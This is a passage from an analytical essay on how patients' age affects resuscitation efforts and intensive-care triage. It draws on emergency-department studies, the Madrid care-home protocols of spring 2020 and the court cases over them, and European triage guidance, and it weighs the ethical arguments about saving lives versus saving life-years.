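Staff also consider factors other than age. Brummell and colleagues studied two emergency departments in the north of England between 2005 and 2007. Their study included 350 hours of observation, eleven patients and 37 interviews. When an 87-year-old whom they call Mrs Craven went into cardiac arrest, a senior nurse asked her age twice within moments, and the team stopped after about fifteen minutes. The same nurse later distinguished "old" patients from "elderly" ones. By "elderly" she meant people worn down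 by illness, even if they were fairly young. She had recently thought that a woman in her early nineties, who had been fit and driving until a couple of years before, had a better chance.

The English researchers regard this kind of sorting as expertise that lets staff act fast on little information. Timmermans saw American staff sort patients in a similar way and called it social rationing. Neither study could establish whether the sorting was accurate, because most patients whom staff expected to die did die after short resuscitation attempts.

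Prognosis does not explain everything, however, because staff sometimes gave the young extra effort that could not help them. One English consultant said he would know that a child was going to die after an hour without a heartbeat, but might still carry on longer than he would for an adult. In *Equal cardiac arrest care* (Årestedt, Israelsson and colleagues, 2026), Swedish staff described attempts on children or adolescents that went on for hours, long after any chance of survival had gone, because nobody wanted to make the decision to stop.

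Prognosis also does not easily explain the treatment of the heroin user. The American team made only a perfunctory attempt at resuscitation, whereas a senior nurse in England said she would continue for much longer with a young person who had taken an overdose.

Timmermans noticed that staff also tried harder when relatives were there and pleaded for the patient. In England, a doctor certified a 68-year-old man dead in the ambulance. Asked whether he would have brought the man inside if the family had been present, he answered, "Probably." But *Factors associated with the decision to terminate resuscitation early*, a study of hospital patients in an East Asian society, found that staff stopped sooner when the family was present from the start. The researchers suggest that good communication with the family had made it easier to stop. Some of the longer attempts elsewhere may have been meant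 to give the family time to accept the death.

### Later tests

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the effort made for patients of different ages with otherwise equal prospects, and to know how much an extra ten minutes of CPR helps an old patient compared with a young one. Stopping sooner is reasonable if the extra time helps the old much less, but if it helps them nearly as much, staff are giving up on some people who could have lived. In a conference abstract in *ESICM LIVES 2016*, Maekawa and colleagues wrote that the young often received longer resuscitation attempts, but that nobody knew how age changed the relationship between duration and outcome.

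Effort differed by age. *Outcomes of In-hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports results from Khan and colleagues, who looked only at patients whose hearts never restarted. This restriction matters because successful attempts end early, so including them would make the durations hard to interpret. The odds of a longer attempt were 81 percent higher for patients aged 18 to 40 than for those over 65. This difference is consistent with both explanations.

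There is better evidence that stopping resuscitation sooner leads to more deaths. *Duration of cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for adults with in-hospital cardiac arrest* describes a study of a large American registry, which found that patients were more likely to survive in hospitals that tended to try for longer. Comparing hospitals partly avoids the problem that doctors persist with patients they think they can save, although hospitals that try longer may also give better care in other ways. Other researchers using the same registry found that patients with a higher predicted chance of survival received longer attempts, so prognosis was guiding effort too.

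Suzuki and colleagues tested whether rescuers treat patients differently because of the number itself when a patient reaches a round age such as 80. An 80-year-old is barely less healthy than a 79-year-old but sounds older, and there is some evidence that surgeons treat 80-year-olds more cautiously after a heart attack. The researchers studied 384,200 cardiac arrests in Japan that a family member had witnessed, so rescuers were likely to know the patient's age. They found no sudden drop in treatment at 60, 70, 80 or 90 by relatives, paramedics or doctors.

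This is evidence against the idea that rescuers sort people by decade, but it is little evidence for or against the kind of prejudice Timmermans described. A steady decline in effort with each year of age would produce no sudden drop. The researchers also measured whether rescuers took certain steps, not how long or how carefully they worked. However, they cite an earlier study of cardiac arrests in hospital that found no sudden change in the length of attempts either.

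Age may affect the decision to continue or stop CPR more than the decision to start it. Paramedics in the Japanese data began chest compressions on about 45 percent of patients in their thirties and 50 percent of those in their eighties. Årestedt and colleagues interviewed twelve Swedish nurses and physicians, who also thought that everyone got CPR at the start, whoever they were. The interviewees saw age as the strongest influence on the later decision to continue or stop, the stage at which Timmermans had found the least equality.

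South Korean data give some idea of what the old lose by this, because doctors there resuscitate very old patients more actively than in many other countries. *Clinical Outcomes and Applicability of Emergency Department Termination-of-Resuscitation Rules in Super-Elderly Patients* reports that one attempt in 42 led to discharge from hospital alive, and one in 155 to survival with good brain function. The sample left out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and those declared dead before they reached hospital, so the survival rates for all very old patients would probably be lower. The great majority of patients died even where staff tried hard, but a team that expected death and withheld resuscitation every time would have lost the few who recovered.

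## Madrid's care homes in the spring of 2020

The emergency room staff whom Sudnow and Timmermans watched judged patients individually and in person. In March 2020 the Madrid region's health department sent care homes written criteria for which residents could go to hospital, and hospital geriatricians applied them by telephone. By the end of April about one in five of the region's care-home residents had died, most of them in the homes.

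The most detailed account is the *Informe de la Comisión Ciudadana por la Verdad* (2024), the report of a citizens' commission on Madrid's care homes. The regional parliament had opened an inquiry in 2020, but it lapsed with an early election, and the conservative People's Party and the further-right Vox refused to revive it. Relatives of the dead then asked for the citizens' commission, and a retired Supreme Court judge chaired it. The commission had no official powers and worked at the request of one side of the dispute, but its death figures come from the regional government's own data, and many of its quotations come from testimony to the parliament's inquiry.

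### The criteria for going to hospital

On 13 March regional officials met heads of geriatrics because, one official later testified, they expected the system to collapse within two days. The region appointed 22 liaison geriatricians, on call from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. To send a resident to hospital, a care-home doctor had to ring one of them, and ambulances did not come without the geriatrician's approval. These rules applied before any decision about intensive care, for which doctors had separate guidance.

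The first criteria reached the homes by message and word of mouth. On 15 March a doctor told the Monte Hermoso home that the geriatrician would ask for a resident's age, illnesses and score on the Barthel index, and was accepting only residents who scored above 62. The index rates how well a person manages everyday tasks such as eating, washing and walking, from 0 to 100 for full independence. One witness had asked that weekend for ambulances for eight residents. The geriatrician accepted two, who had scored 99 and 93. The commission considers this proof that nobody assessed the residents individually. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the geriatrician had heard details of each resident, but a cut-off would have produced the same result.

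Carlos Mur, the region's director of health coordination for care homes, signed the protocol of 18 March. He told the inquiry that there had been up to six drafts, the last on 25 March, and that they started from a document by Javier Martínez Peromingo, then head of geriatrics at a hospital in Móstoles. Mur said he had signed at the geriatricians' request, believing that the health department had approved the text. Martínez Peromingo, however, said that he and his colleagues had agreed with some criteria, but that on 17 March they learned of a second, more restrictive document and told Mur that they disagreed with it. Martínez Peromingo succeeded Mur in May 2020.

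A recorded telephone call suggests how care home doctors understood the rules. A doctor explained to Ramona Carvajal why her mother, Alejina, could not go to hospital. To qualify, the doctor said, a resident had to have a respiratory infection or respiratory failure, be independent, and have no cognitive impairment or other illness, not even diabetes or high blood pressure. These rules had arrived on a Saturday, apparently 21 March. The doctor thought the previous day's version was worse, because it allowed only residents who could walk unaided to go. The doctor called the rules illogical, since nobody could expect a person over 80 to have nothing wrong with them. Alejina had severe arthritis and used a walking frame, but her daughter said her mind was perfectly clear.

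This was one doctor's summary, and it may have been stricter than the text. But Alberto Reyero, the region's minister for social policy, understood the protocol's effect in much the same way. On 31 March he wrote to the health minister, Enrique Ruiz Escudero, that hospitals were refusing almost everyone with grade 3 dependence, the highest grade in Spain's care system. He added that the protocol discriminated directly against people with disabilities and could cause legal problems. The criteria also covered residents with illnesses other than COVID-19, so a resident with a different emergency could also be refused.

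None of these criteria included an age limit. The only report of one is secondhand. Ana Zamora, a public health doctor, testified that staff in the homes had told her the ambulance service was refusing people over 72. The alleged refusals came before the protocol was signed, and no document supports the claim. An 85-year-old who lived in an ordinary flat did not need a liaison geriatrician's permission to go to hospital. The regional government states that a quarter of the patients its hospitals treated were over 80.

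The rule still fell almost entirely on the old, because it applied only to care home residents and excluded the most dependent of them. The exceptions were younger people with disabilities, the group in Reyero's letter. Living in a care home, combined with dependence or dementia, acted as a proxy for age, so the rule had much of the effect of an age limit without stating one.

### Care inside the homes

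The protocols assumed that the homes could treat people whom the hospitals would not take. Madrid's high court ordered the region to provide the homes with medical staff and equipment, a measure known as "medicalisation". The region had about 475 homes. A report from the time on MiraCorredor.tv, a local news site, describes some of the help: primary care staff regularly visited 81 homes, health centres followed up residents, and the region supplied more oxygen and arranged deliveries of medicines from hospital pharmacies.

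The commission concluded that medicalisation did not happen at all, which seems too strong if staff were visiting 81 homes. But it gives convincing evidence that most homes got far too little, partly because officials and people in the care industry agreed with the relatives. Reyero wrote on 11 April that the low number of transfers would have made sense if medical care had reached the homes, "but it has not been so". The president of Spain's geriatrics society, Augusto García Navarro, told the inquiry that residents had to be transferred if their home could not give them the treatment they needed. Vox had called him as a witness, according to records of the Asamblea de Madrid, the regional parliament.

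Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that worked in the homes during the first wave, reported late hospital referrals, weak support from primary care, too little protective equipment and unclear end-of-life procedures (MSF, 2020). City police who inspected the homes recorded similar problems. According to El Venezolano's *Actas policiales constatan el abandono de las residencias en Madrid* (2024), which repeats reporting by the Spanish public broadcaster, managers said in almost every inspection that they lacked protective equipment and tests, so they could not separate infected residents from healthy ones.

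For some residents, care in the home meant sedation. María Paz Villanueva testified that she had been asking since 25 March for a hospital to take her father. A doctor first called her on 7 April, to say that they were going to sedate him. He died the next morning, two days after her mother. Villanueva described her father as able-bodied, so he may have been refused a hospital place even though the criteria did not exclude him.

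According to the commission, the homes were short of money, trained staff and medical support before the pandemic. The regional health department also asked Reyero's department to take patients out of hospitals and into the homes. He replied that he could offer places, but only after someone dealt with the crisis already in the homes. He later complained that residents were still testing positive when hospitals discharged them to the homes.

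### Deaths and transfers

The regional government reported, in answer to a freedom of information request, that 9,470 care-home residents died in March and April 2020, 7,291 of them in the homes and 2,179 in hospital. It attributed 5,795 of the deaths to COVID-19 or similar symptoms. The true number of COVID-19 deaths was probably higher, because homes had almost no tests in the first weeks. Martínez Peromingo and a colleague put the number of residents at about 44,000, which means 21.5 percent died. They also wrote that the roughly 8,300 deaths from 8 March to 19 April were six times the usual number.

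People often describe the 7,291 as residents who died without hospital care, which is nearly but not exactly right. Spain's Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2024) repeated the description when a central government official received the commission's final opinion. On 18 March an emergency department in Parla sent a woman under 80 with pneumonia in both lungs back to her care home, with a note that management did not permit the admission of care-home patients. She died there three days later, so she is counted in the 7,291 although she had reached a hospital. Other residents would have died in those two months in any year, and some of them would not have wanted to move. Based on the sixfold figure, an ordinary year would have had about 1,400 deaths in the same six weeks.

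*Abandonadas a su suerte* (2020), a report by Amnesty International's Spanish section, counted 5,828 care-home deaths with COVID-19 or similar symptoms from 8 March to 1 May, based on regional figures. These were 43 percent of the region's total. The section's director, Esteban Beltrán, told reporters, "Homes are not car parks for elderly people", according to The Local, an English-language news site. Amnesty concluded that the authorities had violated residents' rights to health, life and non-discrimination.

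COVID-19 deaths in March and April equalled 11 percent of care-home places in Madrid, compared with 8.3 percent in Castilla-La Mancha, 6.8 percent in Catalonia and 4.8 percent nationally. These differences partly reflect how early and how widely the virus spread in Madrid, so they do not measure the effect of the protocols.

From 1 January to 6 March, ambulances took an average of 120 residents a day from care homes to hospital. From 7 to 31 March, as infections rose sharply, the average fell to 65. It rose to 130 in April and later settled at about 90. The three lowest days were 20, 21 and 22 March, just after Mur signed the protocol. At the Ballesol Alcalá home, where 90 people died, nobody went to hospital in the first fifteen days of the protocol.

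The fall began on 7 March, eleven days before the signature, so the protocol cannot have started it. Reyero and several home doctors believe that verbal orders came first. A doctor at a home in Alcorcón testified that she could not transfer anyone from 10 to 31 March. Full hospitals could also explain the early fall, in which case the protocol put in writing what they were already doing. The recovery in April came partly from a new option to send residents to medium-stay and long-stay hospitals, which Mur described in testimony.

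It is very uncertain how many of the dead a hospital could have saved. The commission's averages imply about 6,200 transfers to hospital in March and April, and 2,179 residents died in hospital, so roughly two transfers in three did not end in a death there. However, some residents may have gone more than once, not all had COVID-19, and the geriatricians had chosen the fitter ones. The commission also cites a review, led by one of its members, of studies of infected residents who stayed in their care homes. In homes attached to two Madrid hospitals, 37 and 45 percent of these residents died, compared with 8 to 26 percent in other regions. Homes with few tests would mostly have identified the sickest cases, which would raise the Madrid percentages. The commission's conclusion that better prevention and care could have avoided thousands of deaths is plausible, but these data cannot confirm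 the number.

Countries without criteria like Madrid's also failed care-home residents. In November 2020 Sweden's Health and Social Care Inspectorate reported that none of the country's 21 regions had taken full responsibility for the medical care of residents with COVID-19. In the records it examined, about a fifth of residents with confirmed or suspected infection had not had an individual assessment by a doctor. In Madrid a doctor usually considered requests for hospital transfer, at least by telephone, but the criteria often determined the answer in advance.

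### Residents with private insurance

According to the commission, the regional government's own data show that the block on transfers did not apply to residents with private health insurance. Although the region had put public and private hospitals under a single command, the commission found that no care home resident without private insurance was transferred to any of the 68 private hospitals, many of which had empty beds. Two care workers also recalled that most, perhaps all, of the few residents transferred from their homes had private insurance.

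This is difficult to explain by prognosis, because insurance does not make a person with dementia more likely to survive pneumonia. Insured residents may have been somewhat healthier, but that would hardly account for a complete division. Social death does not fit well either, because doctors and officials who thought of dependent residents as people whose lives were over would presumably have thought the same of the insured ones. A simpler explanation is that the region rationed the public beds and did little to open the private ones, so residents with insurance used it to get into private hospitals. Simmons found something similar in much poorer societies, where property secured care for old people who had become helpless.

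### The regional government's defence

The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, rejected almost all of this in a statement for the fifth anniversary of the pandemic. It said that every resident who needed admission went to hospital, that there was no order to the contrary, and that the ambulance service took 11,200 care-home residents to hospital during the first wave. It also said that no politician had signed a protocol and that there had been no discrimination. It put the real number of care-home deaths at 4,100, "and never because they were not helped", and accused Reyero, who it said had been removed for being ineffective, of inventing the higher figure.

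As context for the deaths, the statement also said that Madrid is densely populated and has the country's main airport, where the regional government had asked in vain for stricter controls. It said that Madrid had closed its care homes to visitors before other regions did, set up the network of geriatricians, merged public and private hospitals under one command and built a field hospital in the IFEMA exhibition centre in about 72 hours, while the central government had reacted late and stopped regions from buying their own medical supplies. According to the statement, Spain's main medical societies had supported what Madrid did in hospitals and care homes. The statement called the citizens' commission a left-wing "people's court" and listed its members' political connections. It added that the courts had shelved more than 60 cases, and that the regional government was willing to meet relatives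 but knew of no request from them.

Several of these points are persuasive. Nobody in Madrid chose the shortage, and Mur testified that he wanted to spare front-line staff from making such decisions alone. The figure of 11,200 transfers is consistent with the commission's daily averages only if the first wave lasted from the beginning of March until late June. About half of those transfers would then have come after April, by which time most of the deaths had already happened, so the total does not refute the complaint about March.

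Whether there was an order depends on what counts as one. Ruiz Escudero denied that the protocol was an order or an instruction. But Óscar Álvarez, the manager of the region's social care agency, told the inquiry that homes had no choice, because they had to go through the liaison geriatrician. Mur was an official rather than an elected politician, which matters for who is responsible but made no difference to home doctors trying to get an ambulance.

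The defence of the death figures is the weakest part of the statement. The figure of 7,291 came from the regional government's own answer to the information request, and the statement does not include the basis for the 4,100 figure. The commission found that the field hospital took only 23 care-home residents, although it had advertised more than 5,000 beds and filled about 1,300.

Ayuso, the regional president, has also argued that the residents would have died anyway, which was probably true of some of them. La Marea's *La Comisión por la Verdad ‘sentencia’ a Ayuso* reports the commission's reply that the decisions were "perfectly conscious" and that better care could have prevented thousands of deaths. Both claims are about residents in general, but the courts have mostly had to consider residents individually.

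### The courts

Spanish prosecutors opened almost 500 preliminary files in the first year of the pandemic, and about thirty led to a complaint in court. In October 2020 the Supreme Court set a demanding standard for criminal liability, requiring objective evidence linking a decision to the harm each person suffered. It also wanted courts to investigate who had issued the prohibitions that stopped residents from reaching hospital. The commission complains that prosecutors applied the standard but neglected that investigation.

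In 2026 an investigation of the protocols themselves got further. On 23 June Madrid's provincial court upheld a decision to investigate Mur and Martínez Peromingo over the death of one woman in a care home, according to Público's *La Audiencia de Madrid avala investigar por prevaricación a los exaltos cargos* (2026). They were suspected of *prevaricación*, the offence of a public official who knowingly makes an unjust and arbitrary decision. Mur had named a third doctor, the head of geriatrics at a large public hospital, as one of those responsible for writing the protocols. She was due to testify as a suspect but obtained a postponement, according to RTVE's *Suspendida la declaración como imputada de la doctora* (2026).

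On 14 September the same provincial court upheld the dismissal of a case about a man who had died in a home. El Imparcial's *La justicia vuelve a dar la razón a Ayuso* reports the court's reasons. A forensic doctor had concluded that keeping him in the home was correct and that the benefit of hospital care would have been "very limited, if not nil". The judges found no evidence that anyone had denied him care because of his age, dependence or cognitive decline, and no record that anyone had requested a transfer and been refused. They declined to examine the protocols in general, holding that a criminal investigation must concern specific facts and that the merits of a protocol are a matter of health policy.

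A home's doctor who knew that the geriatrician would refuse had little reason to make a request, so the records would show no refusal. That may or may not have happened to this man, but a court that looks only for refused requests would miss residents for whom nobody made one.

By that autumn, dismissals far outnumbered active investigations. In September El Plural's *Las víctimas de residencias, después de 144 denuncias archivadas* (2026) reported 144 shelved complaints, while Crónica Central's *La Fiscalía de Madrid archiva 179 denuncias sobre la gestión de residencias* (2026) gave 179, citing the prosecutors' annual report for 2025. The relatives' associations blamed the lack of a single joint case but acknowledged that several courts were investigating seriously.

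On 13 October, two years after filing a collective complaint about discriminatory denial of health care, relatives protested about the delays. They said that courts had investigated only one of the 37 cases that prosecutors had asked them to reopen (Cruz, 2026, *El 'caso residencias' se estanca con jueces que no investigan*). Some cases were close to their time limits, and the relatives did not rule out going to the European Court of Human Rights (Bayón, 2026, *Familiares de los fallecidos en residencias en la pandemia denuncian retrasos*). In November the provincial court's judges were asked whether to join the cases, but they returned the question to the judge who had asked it. She had already refused requests to join cases from several districts, and the families were angry to be back where they had started (Cruz, 2026, *Las familias del 'caso residencias' estallan*).

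On 6 December Público's *Archivada la causa por prevaricación contra dos ex altos argos de Ayuso* (2026) reported that a judge had shelved the case against Mur and Martínez Peromingo. The judge found too little evidence of *prevaricación* or of an arbitrary decision, according to El Plural's *Las víctimas de las residencias de Ayuso rechazan un nuevo archivo judicial* (2026). This finding is narrower than the regional government's claim that there was no discrimination, because an official can adopt a bad rule in an emergency, on doctors' advice, without knowing it to be unjust. The relatives called the judge's decision "unacceptable".

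## Age limits in intensive care guidance and the arguments about them

On 6 March 2020 SIAARTI, Italy's society for anaesthesia and intensive care, published advice for hospitals that were running out of beds. One recommendation was that an age limit for admission to intensive care "may ultimately need to be set". Madrid's protocol, which Mur signed twelve days later, named no age limit.

### Italy's two documents

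SIAARTI's doctors wanted to keep scarce beds for patients with a much better chance of survival and more years ahead of them, so that as many people as possible would benefit. They also advised against admitting patients in order of arrival, because later patients could not get a bed once all were full. They did not specify an age limit and left open whether hospitals would need one. Carrieri, Peccatori and Boniolo (2020), in *COVID-19*, quote the recommendation in full and treat it as an early sign of discrimination against older people.

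*Clinical ethics recommendations for the allocation of intensive care treatments* (Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues, 2020) summarised the advice for an international journal in April. In this version, doctors consider a patient's age together with other illnesses and everyday functioning. It leaves out the sentence about an age limit, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the advice milder than it was.

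In July 2020 the Italian National Institute of Health asked SIAARTI and the country's society for legal medicine to draft new criteria. *The Italian document* (Riccioni, Ingravallo and colleagues, 2021) describes these criteria, which the institute published in January 2021. Two of the nine drafters had also written the March advice. Doctors were now to consider age as part of an assessment of the whole patient, with no pre-set cut-offs. The assessment also covered other illnesses, earlier functioning and frailty, the severity of the current illness, the likely effect of intensive care and the patient's wishes.

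A second change may have mattered more to old patients. Under the March 2020 guidance, the first aim was to admit the people most likely to survive, and the second was to save the most years of life. The 2021 group considered only short-term survival, meaning survival for some months after leaving hospital. A healthy 80-year-old who would probably recover no longer lost priority for having fewer years left.

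The institute opened the draft to about 300 scientific and professional societies and to other groups, but only eight organisations rated it. The statement about age got the lowest average rating, though it was still 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. An association of critical care nurses disagreed completely with it and with two other statements on triage. Some critics also objected that doctors could consult the age-adjusted Charlson index, a score of other illnesses that gives a lot of weight to age, so age could still affect decisions through the score.

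### Switzerland, Belgium and Britain

Suppose one intensive care bed is free and two people with severe pneumonia need it. Nora is 45 and Tomas is 78, and their doctors think they are equally likely to recover. SIAARTI's advice of March 2020 would have favoured Nora because she has more years ahead of her. The 2021 document would have given doctors little reason to prefer either.

*Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) compared the guidance of six European countries in April 2020. None recommended a lottery or admission in order of arrival. Several rejected age as a criterion in itself, but some of these still had rules that depended on age. Belgium's intensive care society wrote that age in itself was not a good criterion for deciding that treatment was disproportionate, yet it advised against resuscitating "elderly patients" outside hospital during the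 pandemic.

Similarly, Switzerland's guidance stated that age was not in itself a criterion, but it excluded people over 85 from intensive care when no beds were free. This limit would not have excluded Tomas, but it would have excluded an equally healthy 86-year-old.

The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences (SAMS) has listed the changes it made in later versions of its guidance. In November 2020 it repeated that age, disability and dementia were not criteria in themselves, and added the Clinical Frailty Scale to judge a patient's general condition. A month later it expanded those passages, partly in consultation with the organisations concerned, because they had caused misunderstandings. In the fourth version, of September 2021, it ruled out age, sex, disability, social status and vaccination status as criteria. By then, patients needing intensive care were increasingly young and previously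 healthy.

In the fourth version, SAMS also prioritized patients whose treatment would work quickly over others with the same prognosis. This could still count against Tomas. In *Clinical characteristics and outcomes of 952 hospitalized COVID-19 patients in The Netherlands*, patients aged 70 or over stayed in intensive care a median of eight days longer than those aged 60 or under.

Britain's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), set no age limit but told hospitals to use the Clinical Frailty Scale before admission. If Tomas walks several miles a day and lives without help, he does well on the scale, and his age does not count against him. But if Nora has needed help with washing and dressing since childhood because of a physical disability, the scale would rate her as frail, even though her disability may not affect her recovery from pneumonia. NICE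 corrected this within days. From 25 March 2020 it told hospitals not to use the scale for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities, so they would have had to assess Nora individually. Frailty scores deal better than age limits with differences among people of the same age, but without such an exception they can be unfair to disabled people. The Dutch plan similarly let doctors count frailty in adults under 65 only where it affected their prognosis in intensive care.

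### The Dutch age step

In April 2020, Dutch intensive care units had 1,400 COVID-19 patients and about 1,550 beds in total, and doctors asked for a triage protocol, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). The doctors' federations proposed one that used age as a criterion. In June, Martin van Rijn, the minister for medical care, told parliament that he could not support it, and MPs passed a motion against this use of age, but the federations kept the age step.

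The Dutch plan applied only if the whole country ran out of beds, a stage called phase three or "code black". Doctors would first select on medical grounds. If that left too many patients with equal prospects, priority would go to those likely to need only a short stay, then to health workers who had caught COVID-19 while protective equipment was scarce, then to the younger generation. Generations were 20-year age groups, with everyone aged 80 or over in the last. Doctors would draw lots to break any remaining ties.

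Nora would get the bed because she and Tomas fall into different age groups. If Tomas were 59, they would draw lots, although he would still be 14 years older than she is.

Van Rijn's successor, Tamara van Ark, answered the plan in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Medische Zorg* (2021). Organisations of older people had told her that they understood the use of age groups but thought these groups too broad. The group from 60 to 80 included both people still working and people long retired, and it was hard to explain why someone of 59 had a stronger claim than someone of 61. Van Ark objected to the principle itself, because she believed that an old patient with the same chance of recovery as a young one must not lose life-saving care solely because of age. DutchNews.nl's *Cabinet rules out age as a criterion for an IC bed* (2021) quotes her as saying, "Every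 life is worth the same." She announced a law against selecting by age, under which a lottery would decide between Nora and Tomas.

Van Ark accepted that doctors might prefer younger patients on medical grounds, when those patients had better chances of recovery. Her law would have changed only the last stage of selection, after every medical comparison had ended in a tie.

Two days after the letter, a majority of MPs opposed the law, according to NL Times' *MP's against plan to ban age selection in overcrowded ICUs* (2021). Many had supported it earlier. DutchNews.nl's *MPs change position on IC lottery, ask minister to rethink age criteria* (2021) reports that they now thought the doctors had been careful, and that one party leader argued politicians should not make decisions that belonged to medical experts. Van Ark agreed to talk to everyone involved.

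Abma, Olthuis and colleagues tested the plan that spring, when it still included the age step (*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, 2023). They gave eight triage teams from four hospitals files on invented patients and asked whom they would admit if there were one bed, then two, and so on. The teams mostly followed the plan, but some added their own considerations, for example to avoid choosing by age group. In two hospitals the teams drew lots between a woman of 66 and a man of 61, who were in the same age group.

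Triage teams in a real emergency might behave differently, because they would be legally bound to follow the plan and the stakes would be far higher. But doctors who dislike an age rule can look for a medical reason that makes it unnecessary, and the patient's record will then contain only that reason.

### What hospitals did

The Dutch had not reached code black by January 2021, so nobody had used the age step. In December 2021 Peter van der Voort, the head of intensive care in Groningen, said that his hospital was "technically" there, according to NL Times' *Groningen hospital "technically at code black"* (2021). Doctors were turning away some patients whom they would normally have given the benefit of the doubt. He was describing stricter selection on medical criteria, the first part of phase three, which comes before the age step.

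Dutch hospitals had still admitted fewer old patients to intensive care. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* found that a patient's chance of admission fell with age after 70, although older patients were sicker. The paper attributed this to a policy of not admitting older patients, and excluded everyone over 70 from that part of its analysis. In the study of 952 patients from the first wave, doctors had ruled out intensive care for 312, about a third. *Characteristics and outcome of COVID-19 patients admitted to the ICU* reported that Dutch intensive care patients were older and had worse prospects in the second wave than in the first, which would make sense if doctors had been more selective in the first.

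Some of these patients had probably refused intensive care, and others would not have survived it. The figures do not separate them from patients whom doctors turned away because of their age, but they show that the written rule is a poor guide to practice. Old patients were already much less likely to get an intensive care bed, even though the age step that politicians argued over was not used.

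*Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (Svantesson, Jarl and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study, examined the records of 329 COVID-19 patients aged 65 or over in three hospitals. Of the 206 patients aged 65 to 79, 40 went to intensive care, compared with only two of the 123 aged 80 or over. When the researchers considered age and frailty together, being 80 or over was the only factor significantly linked to not being admitted. With so few admissions, though, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of frailty.

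Frailty did matter in the decisions that doctors recorded. Of the 239 patients with a recorded decision, doctors favoured intensive care for 84 (35 percent) and opposed it for 129, and the remaining decisions were unclear. The abstract gives the favourable share as 31 percent, but in the body of the paper that figure is the proportion of favourable decisions for which doctors gave a reason. Doctors favoured intensive care for 58 of 85 patients with frailty scores of 1 to 4, and for 12 of 111 with higher scores. Age still made a difference after the researchers allowed for frailty.

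A shortage of beds cannot explain these results. The county had expanded its intensive care from 14 beds to 38, and the head of the department later reported that it had not needed to use Sweden's triage guidelines. Prognosis may explain much of the difference, because patients over 80 die in intensive care more often and recover less well. The researchers did not follow up the patients who stayed on the wards to estimate how many might have survived with intensive care.

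For 47 patients the doctors gave high age as a reason, often with no more explanation than "considering age". The researchers also recorded ward rounds and case discussions. In one, two intensive care doctors said that the sudden death of a fit 90-year-old who has had a good life is expected, and better than tormenting the person in intensive care. Their remark resembles that of the American nurse who told Timmermans that people in their seventies and eighties had lived their lives, but the Swedish doctors also worried about the suffering that weeks on a ventilator would cause.

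Doctors in these discussions also argued for patients who showed "grit", and called them fighters. One doctor was unsure about admitting a woman who had kept smoking. Sudnow saw a similar interest in character when patients arrived at the hospital, but in these discussions it sometimes helped old patients. Svantesson and colleagues warn that a shy patient may be just as determined, and that doctors might come to treat visible determination as a sign of human worth.

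Two publications from 2026 suggest that the pattern is not limited to Europe or the pandemic. *Admission to intensive care* (Joynt and Schwarz, 2026), a review of decisions about people aged 80 or over, concludes that older age lowers a patient's chance of admission wherever doctors ration beds. It also finds that some old people receive aggressive treatment they did not want, especially where beds are plentiful. Many old people place a high value on staying alive, while many others consider permanent dependence worse than death. A low admission rate could therefore reflect either prejudice or respect for patients' wishes.

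*Trends in admission, resource use and outcomes among elderly patients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,535 intensive care patients at one Beijing hospital. The share aged 80 or over fell from 13.2 percent in 2014 to 9.0 percent in 2021, while their share of all the hospital's admissions fell only from 6.3 to 5.8 percent. This suggests that doctors had become more selective about whom they sent to intensive care. But the hospital was treating more intensive care patients overall, so the number of very old patients may hardly have changed. The death rate among them fell from 20.7 to 10.2 percent, either because care improved or because doctors were choosing stronger patients. The decline remained after adjustment for illness severity, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second. Studies found that the share of very old patients rose in Australia, South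 Korea and Denmark, and fell in Scotland.

### Saving more lives, or more years

The most widely accepted argument for counting age is that it saves more lives. Suppose Nora, the younger patient, has a 70 percent chance of surviving intensive care and Tomas has a 40 percent chance. Over a hundred such pairs, about 70 people would survive intensive care if the younger patient always got the bed, compared with 40 if the older one did. Younger patients also tend to leave sooner, so a bed can serve more of them. If Nora would need it for 12 days and Tomas for 20, one bed could serve five patients like her in 60 days, but only three like him.

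The calculation changes if we consider each patient's chance of surviving without the bed. Suppose Nora has a 40 percent chance on an ordinary ward and Tomas has 5 percent. Intensive care then adds 30 points to her chance and 35 to his, so giving him the bed saves more lives. In *Should we deny ICU admission to the elderly?*, Haas, de Lange and colleagues (2020) favour priority for the young in a shortage, and also describe the aim as the greatest increase in the chance of survival. A rule based only on survival in intensive care can exclude the old people who would gain most from admission.

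People of the same age also vary greatly in health. Haas and colleagues write that a fit 90-year-old may sometimes be a better candidate than a vulnerable 65-year-old. Age and frailty were only moderately correlated among the Swedish patients (0.45). If Nora has advanced heart failure and Tomas is healthy apart from his pneumonia, a doctor who wants to save the most lives should choose Tomas. The aim of saving the most lives therefore supports using age as one predictor among several, to the extent that it is accurate, but not setting an age limit.

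An age limit has some practical advantages. A doctor can apply it in seconds and cannot make an exception for a patient who seems likeable or protests. But some healthy old people who would have recovered with life support die.

The argument from life-years gives Nora priority even when she and Tomas have the same chance of recovery. If she would live another 35 years and he would live another nine, saving her produces almost four times as many years of life. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, accept that saving more years is valuable but do not think it is enough on its own. They consider it unclear whether doctors should save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Saving the 20-year-old would produce 60 years of life rather than 30, but would save one person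 rather than three.

The best objection to counting life-years is that it disadvantages people whose disabilities shorten their lives. Suppose Nora has a genetic condition from which she will probably die at 52. Treatment would then give her seven more years and Tomas nine, so he gets the bed, and she loses it because of a condition that has already shortened her life. Weighting years by quality of life makes this worse, because it also counts disabled people's years for less. Persad and colleagues reject quality weighting for this reason. Counting unweighted years avoids judging how good a disabled person's life is, but it still penalises people who are expected to die early. The Italian and Swiss move to short-term survival avoids most of this problem, but it treats gaining nine years and gaining 35 as equal.

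### Fair innings and equal worth

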